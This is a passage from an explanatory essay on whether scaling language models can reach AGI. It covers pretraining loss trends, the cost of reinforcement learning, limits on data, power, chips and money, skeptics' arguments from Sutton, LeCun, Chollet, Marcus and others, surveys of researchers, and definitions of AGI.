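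A customer may not care about partial credit, since an invoice with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring changes. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on certain tasks until their loss fell below a threshold, even with partial credit. The induction heads that let a model copy a pattern from its context also form abruptly during training. Better scoring can make many abilities easier to forecast, but only if researchers already know which ability to look for.

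In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should track overall progress by pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI measured these on its own computer code, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. That forecast may well be right, but we can't infer from it whether the abilities will include, say, learning from a client's corrections.

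Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the response, gives figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index used by Anthropic |
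|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either, but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. So in this period, OpenAI gained more from training models to reason than from improving their predictions.

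### What more reinforcement learning costs

A success rate can't go above 100%, so gains from reinforcement learning must eventually flatten out. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how. Success followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^B)

C is the computing power used, R₀ is the starting success rate, M is the ceiling, H is the computing power needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1. Using H brings the model to 40%, using ten times as much brings it to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only about three points. Some changes to the training method only made learning faster, while others also changed the ceiling. A developer near the ceiling therefore gains more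 from a method that raises it than from more computing power.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much further gains would cost. The calculation had three steps.

1. OpenAI had published charts of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in computation while answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take about a 10,000-fold increase.
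2. Earlier studies suggested that a thousandfold increase in computation while answering is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training. A hundredfold increase is roughly what separated each of the first four GPT models from the next.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation while answering. One more step of that size from reinforcement learning alone would therefore take about a millionfold increase.

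Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total cost. In the table, pretraining costs 1 unit, and spending on reinforcement learning grows tenfold with each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row. Ord concluded that the gains available for little compute were nearly over. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute partly because it gives the model so little information. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning may write thousands of tokens and get a single score.

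Ord's estimate relies heavily on one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its o1 charts. The estimate also assumes that the training method stays the same, but Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that a better method could change both the slope and the ceiling.

### Paying for longer answers

Ord found that most of the early gain from reasoning models came from letting them write more before they answered, about 30 times as much in one example. A company that answers a billion questions a day at one cent each spends $10 million a day. If the model writes 30 times as much for each question, that rises to roughly $300 million a day. The company can reserve the extra writing for hard questions, but an agent working on a hard task for days needs it throughout.

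Critics of this pessimistic view reply that the same work needs less and less computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. i-SCOOP, summarising a Google DeepMind report, gives similar figures for the longer trend. Better hardware multiplies effective computing power by about 1.5 a year, more investment by about 2.5, and more efficient algorithms by at least 3, for a combined factor of about 11 a year.

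Ord counts these efficiency gains separately because they come from adding researchers, not chips. This matters for forecasting because a chip shortage would directly slow the progress that comes from adding chips, while efficiency gains depend on whether researchers, with growing help from AI, keep finding improvements.

Progress didn't slow after Ord's estimate. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly faster than before. This doesn't refute the calculation about reinforcement learning, because developers had found a way to improve pretraining quickly again.

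### Pretraining in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures from inside a major developer as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

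Steady growth in computing power can't explain this. Under a formula like Chinchilla's, each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the last, so the line should flatten. OpenAI must have made an unusually large jump in computing power or found better methods or data, but we can't tell which from the loss figures. Those figures also cover only code, so predictions of other kinds of text may have improved less.

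Better methods probably account for much of the recent acceleration in AI progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of it comes from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic has since provided stronger evidence. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, quotes the company's statement that most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including reinforcement learning, and that many took considerably fewer. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022, so Anthropic built models far more capable than GPT-4 with at most about five times as much computation.

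The statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more compute. Outside observers guess that those took about 10²⁷ operations, based on how many chips Anthropic had. The largest training run with a known estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

### Data, power, chips and money

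Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The estimate is uncertain for recent years because developers disclose little. This growth can't continue for long without large changes in at least one of the things it depends on.

**Data.** The Chinchilla paper recommends about 20 training tokens per weight, and training takes about 6 operations per weight per token. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁷ operations would use about 58 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch estimated that people had written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, although the true figure could be three times higher or lower. A run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations would use all 300 trillion. If the largest runs used 10²⁷ operations in 2026 and grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size in 2028.

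Developers can postpone the date when they run out of new text to train on. Experiments from 2023 found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training on new text, which would put the date at around 2030. Developers can also use text generated by models, and in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own attempts at tasks. But many newer designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and these tend to need more than 20 training tokens for each weight in use, which brings the date forward.

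**Power.** AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 are already under construction or in planning. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about two and a half times as much after 14 months, which is well short of fivefold growth a year. To keep up that fivefold pace, developers will have to train on several sites at once, use their chips more efficiently or train for longer.

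Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. A run that takes too long would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods.

**Chips.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as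 fast as chip production.

The money required could limit further scaling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Total investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers use most of the supply, fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the whole economy.

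Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because companies would still add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers would keep finding better methods. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, expects a gradual slowdown. Developers multiplied the size of their largest models by ten between 2025 and 2026. Nesov expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that to take four, ending in 2032. He says a breakthrough, such as continual learning, could change this outlook.

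### What this means for acting and learning

Researchers have measured the effect of computing power on some of the abilities at issue in the oracle debate much better than on others.

| Ability | What has improved it | Measured against computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Larger models and more data | Yes |
| Solving problems that a program can check | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Yes, for particular methods and tests |
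| Carrying out long tasks | All three kinds of scaling, plus better harnesses | Mostly against release dates |
| Learning from the context window | Larger models and training on longer texts | In part |
| Improving from task to task through notes | Newer models and better notes | No |
| Learning lastingly by changing weights | New training methods | Not in large models |

Larger models learn better from their context, as the GPT-3 results showed, but scale alone did less to improve how well they act. GPT-4 was among the largest models of 2023 and was still a poor agent. Agents became much better at recovering from mistakes after reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Their initiative comes mostly from the harness, the software that runs the model.

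METR's time horizons show rapid progress on long tasks, but METR plots them against each model's release date. Newer models have had more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses, so the trend doesn't show what improving only one of these would do.

The Chinchilla formula can't predict whether more scale would enable lasting learning after training ends, because its only variables are the number of weights and the amount of training text.

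Some evidence suggests that scale indirectly helps with lasting learning. Self-distillation beat ordinary finetuning only on the two larger of the three models tested, and newer models gained more from practice at Epoch's board game than older ones did. But three small models are too few to establish a scaling law, and the newer models in the board game differed from the older ones in much more than size.

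More computing power can also run more copies of a model. The Google DeepMind report that i-SCOOP summarises describes a hypothetical human-level AI so expensive to run that only 1,000 copies can operate at once. If that number grew tenfold each year, 100 million copies could run after five years. They could do an enormous amount of work, but if they shared the same fixed weights, each copy could act on a particular client's preference for order numbers only if it had access to a note about that preference.

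A direct test of whether scale improves learning would be simple to design but expensive to run. Researchers could train models of several sizes in the same way, give each the same long series of tasks with and without its experience from earlier tasks, and plot the gain from that experience against the computing power used in training. They could then repeat the test with a method that updates the weights. Until someone does this at large scale, predictions about whether bigger models will ever learn lastingly must rely on arguments about how the models work.

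## Why do some researchers think scaling language models cannot yield AGI?

Researchers who doubt that scaling will yield AGI mostly agree that it makes language models better. They think the models lack something that more of the same training can't supply, but they disagree about what that is. Many of their arguments date from when "scaling" usually meant larger pretraining runs, so they may not apply to models also trained with reinforcement learning.

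### Imitating people

Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that language models learn what people would say, when they should learn what happens after someone acts. He thinks an intelligent system needs a goal, because without one no action is better than any other. It also needs a way to find out that it was wrong. Pretraining provides neither. Predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes next, so Sutton doesn't count accurate prediction as a goal. The text shows what someone wrote, but usually not whether writing it was a good idea. A model trained on thousands of demand letters can imitate them, but the letters don't show which customers paid.

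Patel replied that pretraining is only a starting point that makes a model good enough to get some answers right, and that reinforcement learning can then give it a goal and correct its mistakes. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a mathematical proof, but said that mathematics is largely calculation, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned from experience. Sutton also thinks that people who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and that methods which learn from experience then overtake theirs. In Go, for example, AlphaGo started by imitating human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games out of 100 against the version that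 had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The Go example doesn't carry over easily to most work. A program that plays Go at random still finishes the game with a winner, so it gets useful feedback from its first game. A program that typed random characters would almost never repair any software, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. Imitation may be the only practical way to reach the first success.

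Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said he sees infants trying things and watching the results, and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this copying a small addition to trial and error. That addition is a large part of what AGI is supposed to reproduce, however, since squirrels don't do most of the cognitive tasks that people do.

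Recent results have weakened the claim that language models have no goal and get no correction. Agents trained on whole tasks now recover from their own mistakes, and they have to discover the consequences of their actions, such as a failed software test. Sutton also said that nothing surprises a language model, meaning that it won't change when its prediction is wrong. But ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra playing a maze game in a harness that let it run its own code. Astra wrote one program to model how the guards moved and another to compare its predictions with what it saw.

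Astra's weights didn't change, though, so what it learned would last only in its notes and programs. Sutton's more recent statements emphasize this limitation. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Khurram Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. That objection applies to any model whose weights stay fixed, whether or not it was first trained to imitate people.

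### Models of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models lack an adequate world model, a means of predicting how an action will change the world, which people use to plan. He thinks that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world, and that producing one token after another is a poor substitute for comparing the results of several possible actions. In 2022 he proposed a design that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen. If someone pushes a glass off a table, the system should predict that the glass will break, but not where each piece will land. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on such systems.

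Researchers use the term "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can contain an implicit world model. So a language model might represent the current state of something without being able to predict how an action would change it.

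There is good evidence that language models can represent states. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave the network a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

A model can also predict well while representing the world inaccurately. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

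Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

Suppose we want to know how often an agent expects a customer to answer the phone. We let it choose between two goals, getting an answer on more than k of the next 100 calls or on k or fewer, and see which it pursues. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it picks "more than k" when k is below 80 and "k or fewer" when k is above 80, it must be acting as if each call has about an 80% chance of being answered.

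Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate has an error. Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, n the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Then

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, an agent must know P to within about 0.08 to handle goals of 51 steps, and to within about 0.04 to handle goals of 201 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans therefore needs a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that this doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate results, since nobody can recover a world model from their choices.

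The theorem assumes a finite world whose rules never change and which the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result, but a business whose customers change their habits still violates the assumption of fixed rules.

LeCun could accept all of this, because the theorem confirms that general agents need world models and doesn't guarantee that a language model will ever become a general agent. It does show that a world model doesn't have to be a separate component that engineers build in. If training makes a language model good enough at long and varied tasks, it will have a world model of those tasks, whatever its design.

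The results of 2026 support LeCun's critics in games and software, where agents now carry out long plans, but they provide much less evidence about the physical world. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Ege Erdil predicted in November that by the next year AI systems would control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. This suggests that AI systems do not yet understand cloth as well as a five-year-old does.

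### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes skill from intelligence. He defines skill as being good at a familiar task, which comes with enough practice or training data, and intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new. On this view, a language model that passes more exams may only be getting good at more familiar tasks, without becoming more intelligent.

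Chollet's best evidence was the first ARC test, a set of small visual puzzles that each follow a different rule. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and early 2025, but even GPT-4.5 solved only about 10% of the puzzles, while people solved more than 95%. In an August 2024 talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued that language models could not scale to AGI and that their apparent progress on weak points came from superficial fixes. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that Chollet also said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years.

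In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the same test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The system had trained on the test's public puzzles. Chollet still called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and said everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

Chollet later made a narrower claim. In a 2025 conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he argued that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation. He credited the new scores to test-time adaptation, methods that let a system adjust to each problem as it works on it, for example by reasoning at length. At the time, o3 solved one or two percent of the puzzles in the second ARC test. The best score in November 2026 was 95.8%, according to ARC Prize.

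Chollet's forecast for the third test, ARC-AGI-3, was also too cautious. In February 2026 he expected it to last about a year, or less if AI companies targeted it, according to a quotation in a forum thread with intenex. Astra nearly completed the test in September, less than six months after its launch.

The claim about pretraining may still be correct. All leading models now combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so their scores can't show what pretraining alone would have achieved. But the claim matters less than it did in 2024, when Chollet applied his conclusion to language models in general.

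In 2025 Chollet wanted to build an alternative that works like a programmer, with a neural network suggesting promising ideas and a separate symbolic part assembling them into a program for the problem at hand. In the harness where it could run code, Astra wrote its own search algorithms, planners and small libraries for each game. So a language model with a code tool can apparently do part of what Chollet thought would require a new design.

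The surviving part of the argument is the suspicion that models generalise best where their developers have prepared them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares it. In a November 2025 interview, he compared current models to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice. He thought that another student, who did well after only 100 hours, would probably have the better career. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) adds that he expected another hundredfold increase in scale to help but not to transform what models can do, and that he thought the field was returning to an "age of research". If better methods are the main reason for the progress of 2026, his forecast was partly right, although the models are still language models.

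### Unreliable reasoning

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks become unreliable on cases that differ from their training examples, because they learn associations and do not dependably apply rules. Someone who understands the rules of addition, for example, can apply them to numbers of any length. Marcus wants to combine networks with symbolic systems, which use explicit rules and variables as ordinary software does.

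Experience with new models gives this argument some support. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, says that people call each new model AGI, then start to find it dumb after using it for a month or so. He expects models to keep catching up with people in particular areas, but says that the areas where models have poor judgment or can't check their own work become bottlenecks.

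Unreliability alone doesn't show that scaling must fail, since success rates on many tasks have risen steadily. Marcus's argument also requires that networks can't learn to use rules dependably, and Astra's compact notation for the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence against that. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the notation "*extraordinarily* vindicating" for symbolic world models. The notation does support the view that symbols help, but a neural network wrote it as text, with no symbolic component built into the standard test. The result therefore weakens the argument that language models can't supply what Marcus thinks is missing.

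Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage is one way to find out. In late 2024 they agreed on ten tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of general ability, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Marcus wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

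One of the tasks is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Within days, OpenAI announced that Astra had done this for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof. Converting that one proof is impressive, but the bet requires a system that can convert proofs in general.

### How much data learning takes

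By the age of 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. Llama 3.1 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much language. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, sees this as a sign that something is wrong. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people from less reading and would not need to read the entire internet.

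The ratio depends on what counts as data. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves have two million fibres and each carries ten bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

LeCun estimated that a large language model is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, so by this measure the child has had about 50 times as much data. He uses the figure to argue for training on video, but it also suggests that children may not be such efficient learners. However, total bytes are a weak measure of useful information, because one second of vision is usually almost the same as the next. Children blind from birth receive far less visual data and still learn to speak and reason.

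Evolution also complicates the comparison, because a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a language model starts from random weights. Perhaps we should compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together. The human genome is too small to hold anything like the contents of a trained model, though. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is less than a thousandth of the 810 gigabytes that Llama 3.1 405B takes up. But evolution could have passed on a very good way of learning, which Bach says the models lack.

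Optimists accept that models learn inefficiently but deny that it matters. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts models at a millionth of human efficiency during training and gives the optimists' reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. They also argue that users care about how fast the finished model learns within one conversation, which has improved. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 supports this reply.

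Patel argues that many skills are too hard to practise repeatedly. A coding agent can attempt the same repair a thousand times on identical copies of a project, but nobody can run the same election or found the same company a thousand times, and the result may take years to arrive. Patel says such work lacks "grindability". Even at using ordinary websites, agents improved more slowly than at coding, Patel argues, because a thousand agents can't practise on a real shop's checkout page and realistic copies take a lot of labour to build. Astra has since scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so this particular obstacle seems to be shrinking.

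Simulation might reduce the need for real experience in other areas. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, could probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after each had played it for two hours. For every step in the real game, it played dozens of simulated steps using a learned model of the game. Patel suggests that language models could build practice environments from what they encounter at work, but considers this speculative because a business is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. The argument from sample efficiency therefore still largely holds for business work.

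### Learning on the job

Patel's own main doubt is that current models don't improve at a job the way an employee does. By mid-2025 Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for the podcast. They did these jobs about half as well as Patel wanted, and feedback didn't make them better the next time. Much of an employee's value comes from knowledge picked up at work, such as which colleague to ask and which mistakes keep recurring. Patel argues that a model that can't accumulate such knowledge will remain of limited use, even if its first attempt is better than a new employee's.

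In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that AI companies spend heavily on training models to use particular software, such as web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Even a model that could learn Excel on the job would waste time learning it separately in a million offices, when its developer could teach it once for all of them. Companies also train employees who can learn by themselves. A developer could therefore spend heavily on teaching models skills in advance and still expect them to learn on the job, although it would be strange to rely on advance teaching for everything.

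In the 2026 essay, Patel gives the strongest reply to the second half. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive. If a context window could hold six months of work, a model might learn the job without any change to its weights.

Patel objects that this would take too much memory. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights. By contrast, the weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less. A person seems to do something in between, keeping the lessons of a working day and forgetting most of the details. Newer designs store much less per token, and Patel doesn't consider the network's design the main bottleneck.

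Written notes take up far less space, but Patel doubts that they can pass on a skill. If a series of students each tried the saxophone once and left notes for the next, he argues, none of them would learn to play. Agents make only modest gains from practice, which is consistent with this view.

In September 2026 Patel asked three researchers which technical obstacle would most likely explain why superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, if that turned out to be the case. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that models might become extremely good at whatever people put into a test, while training environments still differed from reality and continual learning remained unsolved. This was close to Patel's own view, but Millidge thought it unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice. Schulman agreed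 with Millidge's description of the obstacle. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, said the answer depends on how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

None of them treated continual learning as impossible, and neither does Patel, who expects language models to reach AGI before other designs do. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model could work alongside someone for a week, get approval for its work, and then train what it had learned into its weights, perhaps by self-distillation. So the argument counts only against scaling today's training, and gives little reason to think that developers would have to abandon language models.

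### An impossibility proof

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the much stronger claim that nobody can build human-like AI in any practical amount of time by training it on data. They offer a mathematical proof in a 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and get unlimited error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. They show that a fast method for finding such a program would also give a fast way to solve a problem that has been proved NP-hard. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's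 size, n. If the time grows as n³, doubling n multiplies it by eight, but if it grows as 2ⁿ, adding just ten to n multiplies it by about a thousand.

Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. In the hard problem that the proof relies on, the examples can follow almost any pattern, including ones constructed to be as difficult as possible. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, and nobody has shown that these are among the difficult ones. The same assumption about photographs would lead to the false conclusion that no machine can learn to recognise cats.

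Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to say which patterns the examples can follow. They would also have to take into account that each learning method learns some patterns much more easily than others. A transformer might learn most conceivable patterns badly but those in human language well.

New results can't settle this dispute, because the theorem is about how difficulty grows, and no single system can refute a claim like that. Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that resembles human thought. But if the proof were sound, it would also rule out learning human-like behaviour from examples with LeCun's design or anyone else's, so it gives no reason to doubt language models in particular.

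### What surveys of researchers show

The most cited survey on this question comes from a panel on the future of AI research organised by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI. In March 2025, the panel reported the views of 475 respondents, mostly academics. According to Voss, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Respondents may have understood "current AI approaches" differently, some as larger pretraining runs and others as also including reinforcement learning, tools and memory. Someone who expected a language model to become AGI with one new training method could reasonably have answered "very unlikely". The answers also predate most of the evidence about agents.

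In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether scaling up existing techniques with the data and computing power that could become available this century would practically solve any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, far fewer than the 47% that respondents had guessed.

Researchers can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from the same question in 2022. The researchers were not asked which methods would achieve this.

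Individual forecasts have since changed quickly, in both directions. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Patel reports that by late November, Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that AI would outperform every human expert before 2029. Erdil put that chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Because an expert's forecast can change that much in ten months, the AAAI figure is better evidence of what researchers thought in early 2025 than of what they think now.

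## Must an AGI learn and act, and do current systems qualify?

Whether an AGI must learn and act, and whether current systems qualify, depends on the definition of AGI. Some definitions require a system to act in pursuit of goals, others require it to keep what it learns, and one that scholars debated in 2026 requires neither. AGI Society points out that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

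### Success across environments

The definition that most clearly requires action is a mathematical one. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who devised the ideal agent AIXI, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

Υ = Σ 2^−K × V, summed over all environments that a computer program could describe.

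V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^−K, so simple environments count most. Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that gets 0.6 in all three scores 0.6 × 7/8, or 0.525, and counts as slightly more intelligent.

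The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so to do well it has to learn from the results of its actions and remember them for as long as the environment lasts. It doesn't have to rewrite itself, though. AIXI's program never changes, and it learns only by taking its whole history into account, much as a language model might if its context window had no limit. By this measure, a system with frozen weights can still be intelligent, but forgetting is an obstacle.

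The measure is a scale with no threshold for AGI, and nobody can calculate it exactly because no program can compute K for every environment.

### Learning any human skill

François Chollet and ARC Prize define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system with thousands of built-in skills wouldn't qualify if it could never learn another. The definition doesn't specify how long a skill must last, but we wouldn't normally say that someone had acquired the skill of driving if they learned on Monday and couldn't drive on Tuesday. It doesn't mention action either, but many skills, including playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, can only be learned by trying things.

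Whether current systems qualify depends partly on what "efficiently" means. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did, but it was much less efficient with money. ARC Prize reports that the run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, while people were paid about $13 for each game they attempted. The same sum would have covered more than 1,400 human attempts. The energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

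In the 2019 paper that introduced this approach, Chollet also accounted for built-in knowledge and earlier practice. He considered a system more intelligent if it needed less of either to reach the same level of skill. This makes Astra's result harder to interpret, because its training may have included many similar games.

### Performance and autonomy

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels for rating AI systems. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and higher levels require matching the top 10% or 1%. An "emerging" AGI only has to equal an unskilled person or do somewhat better, and Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at that level.

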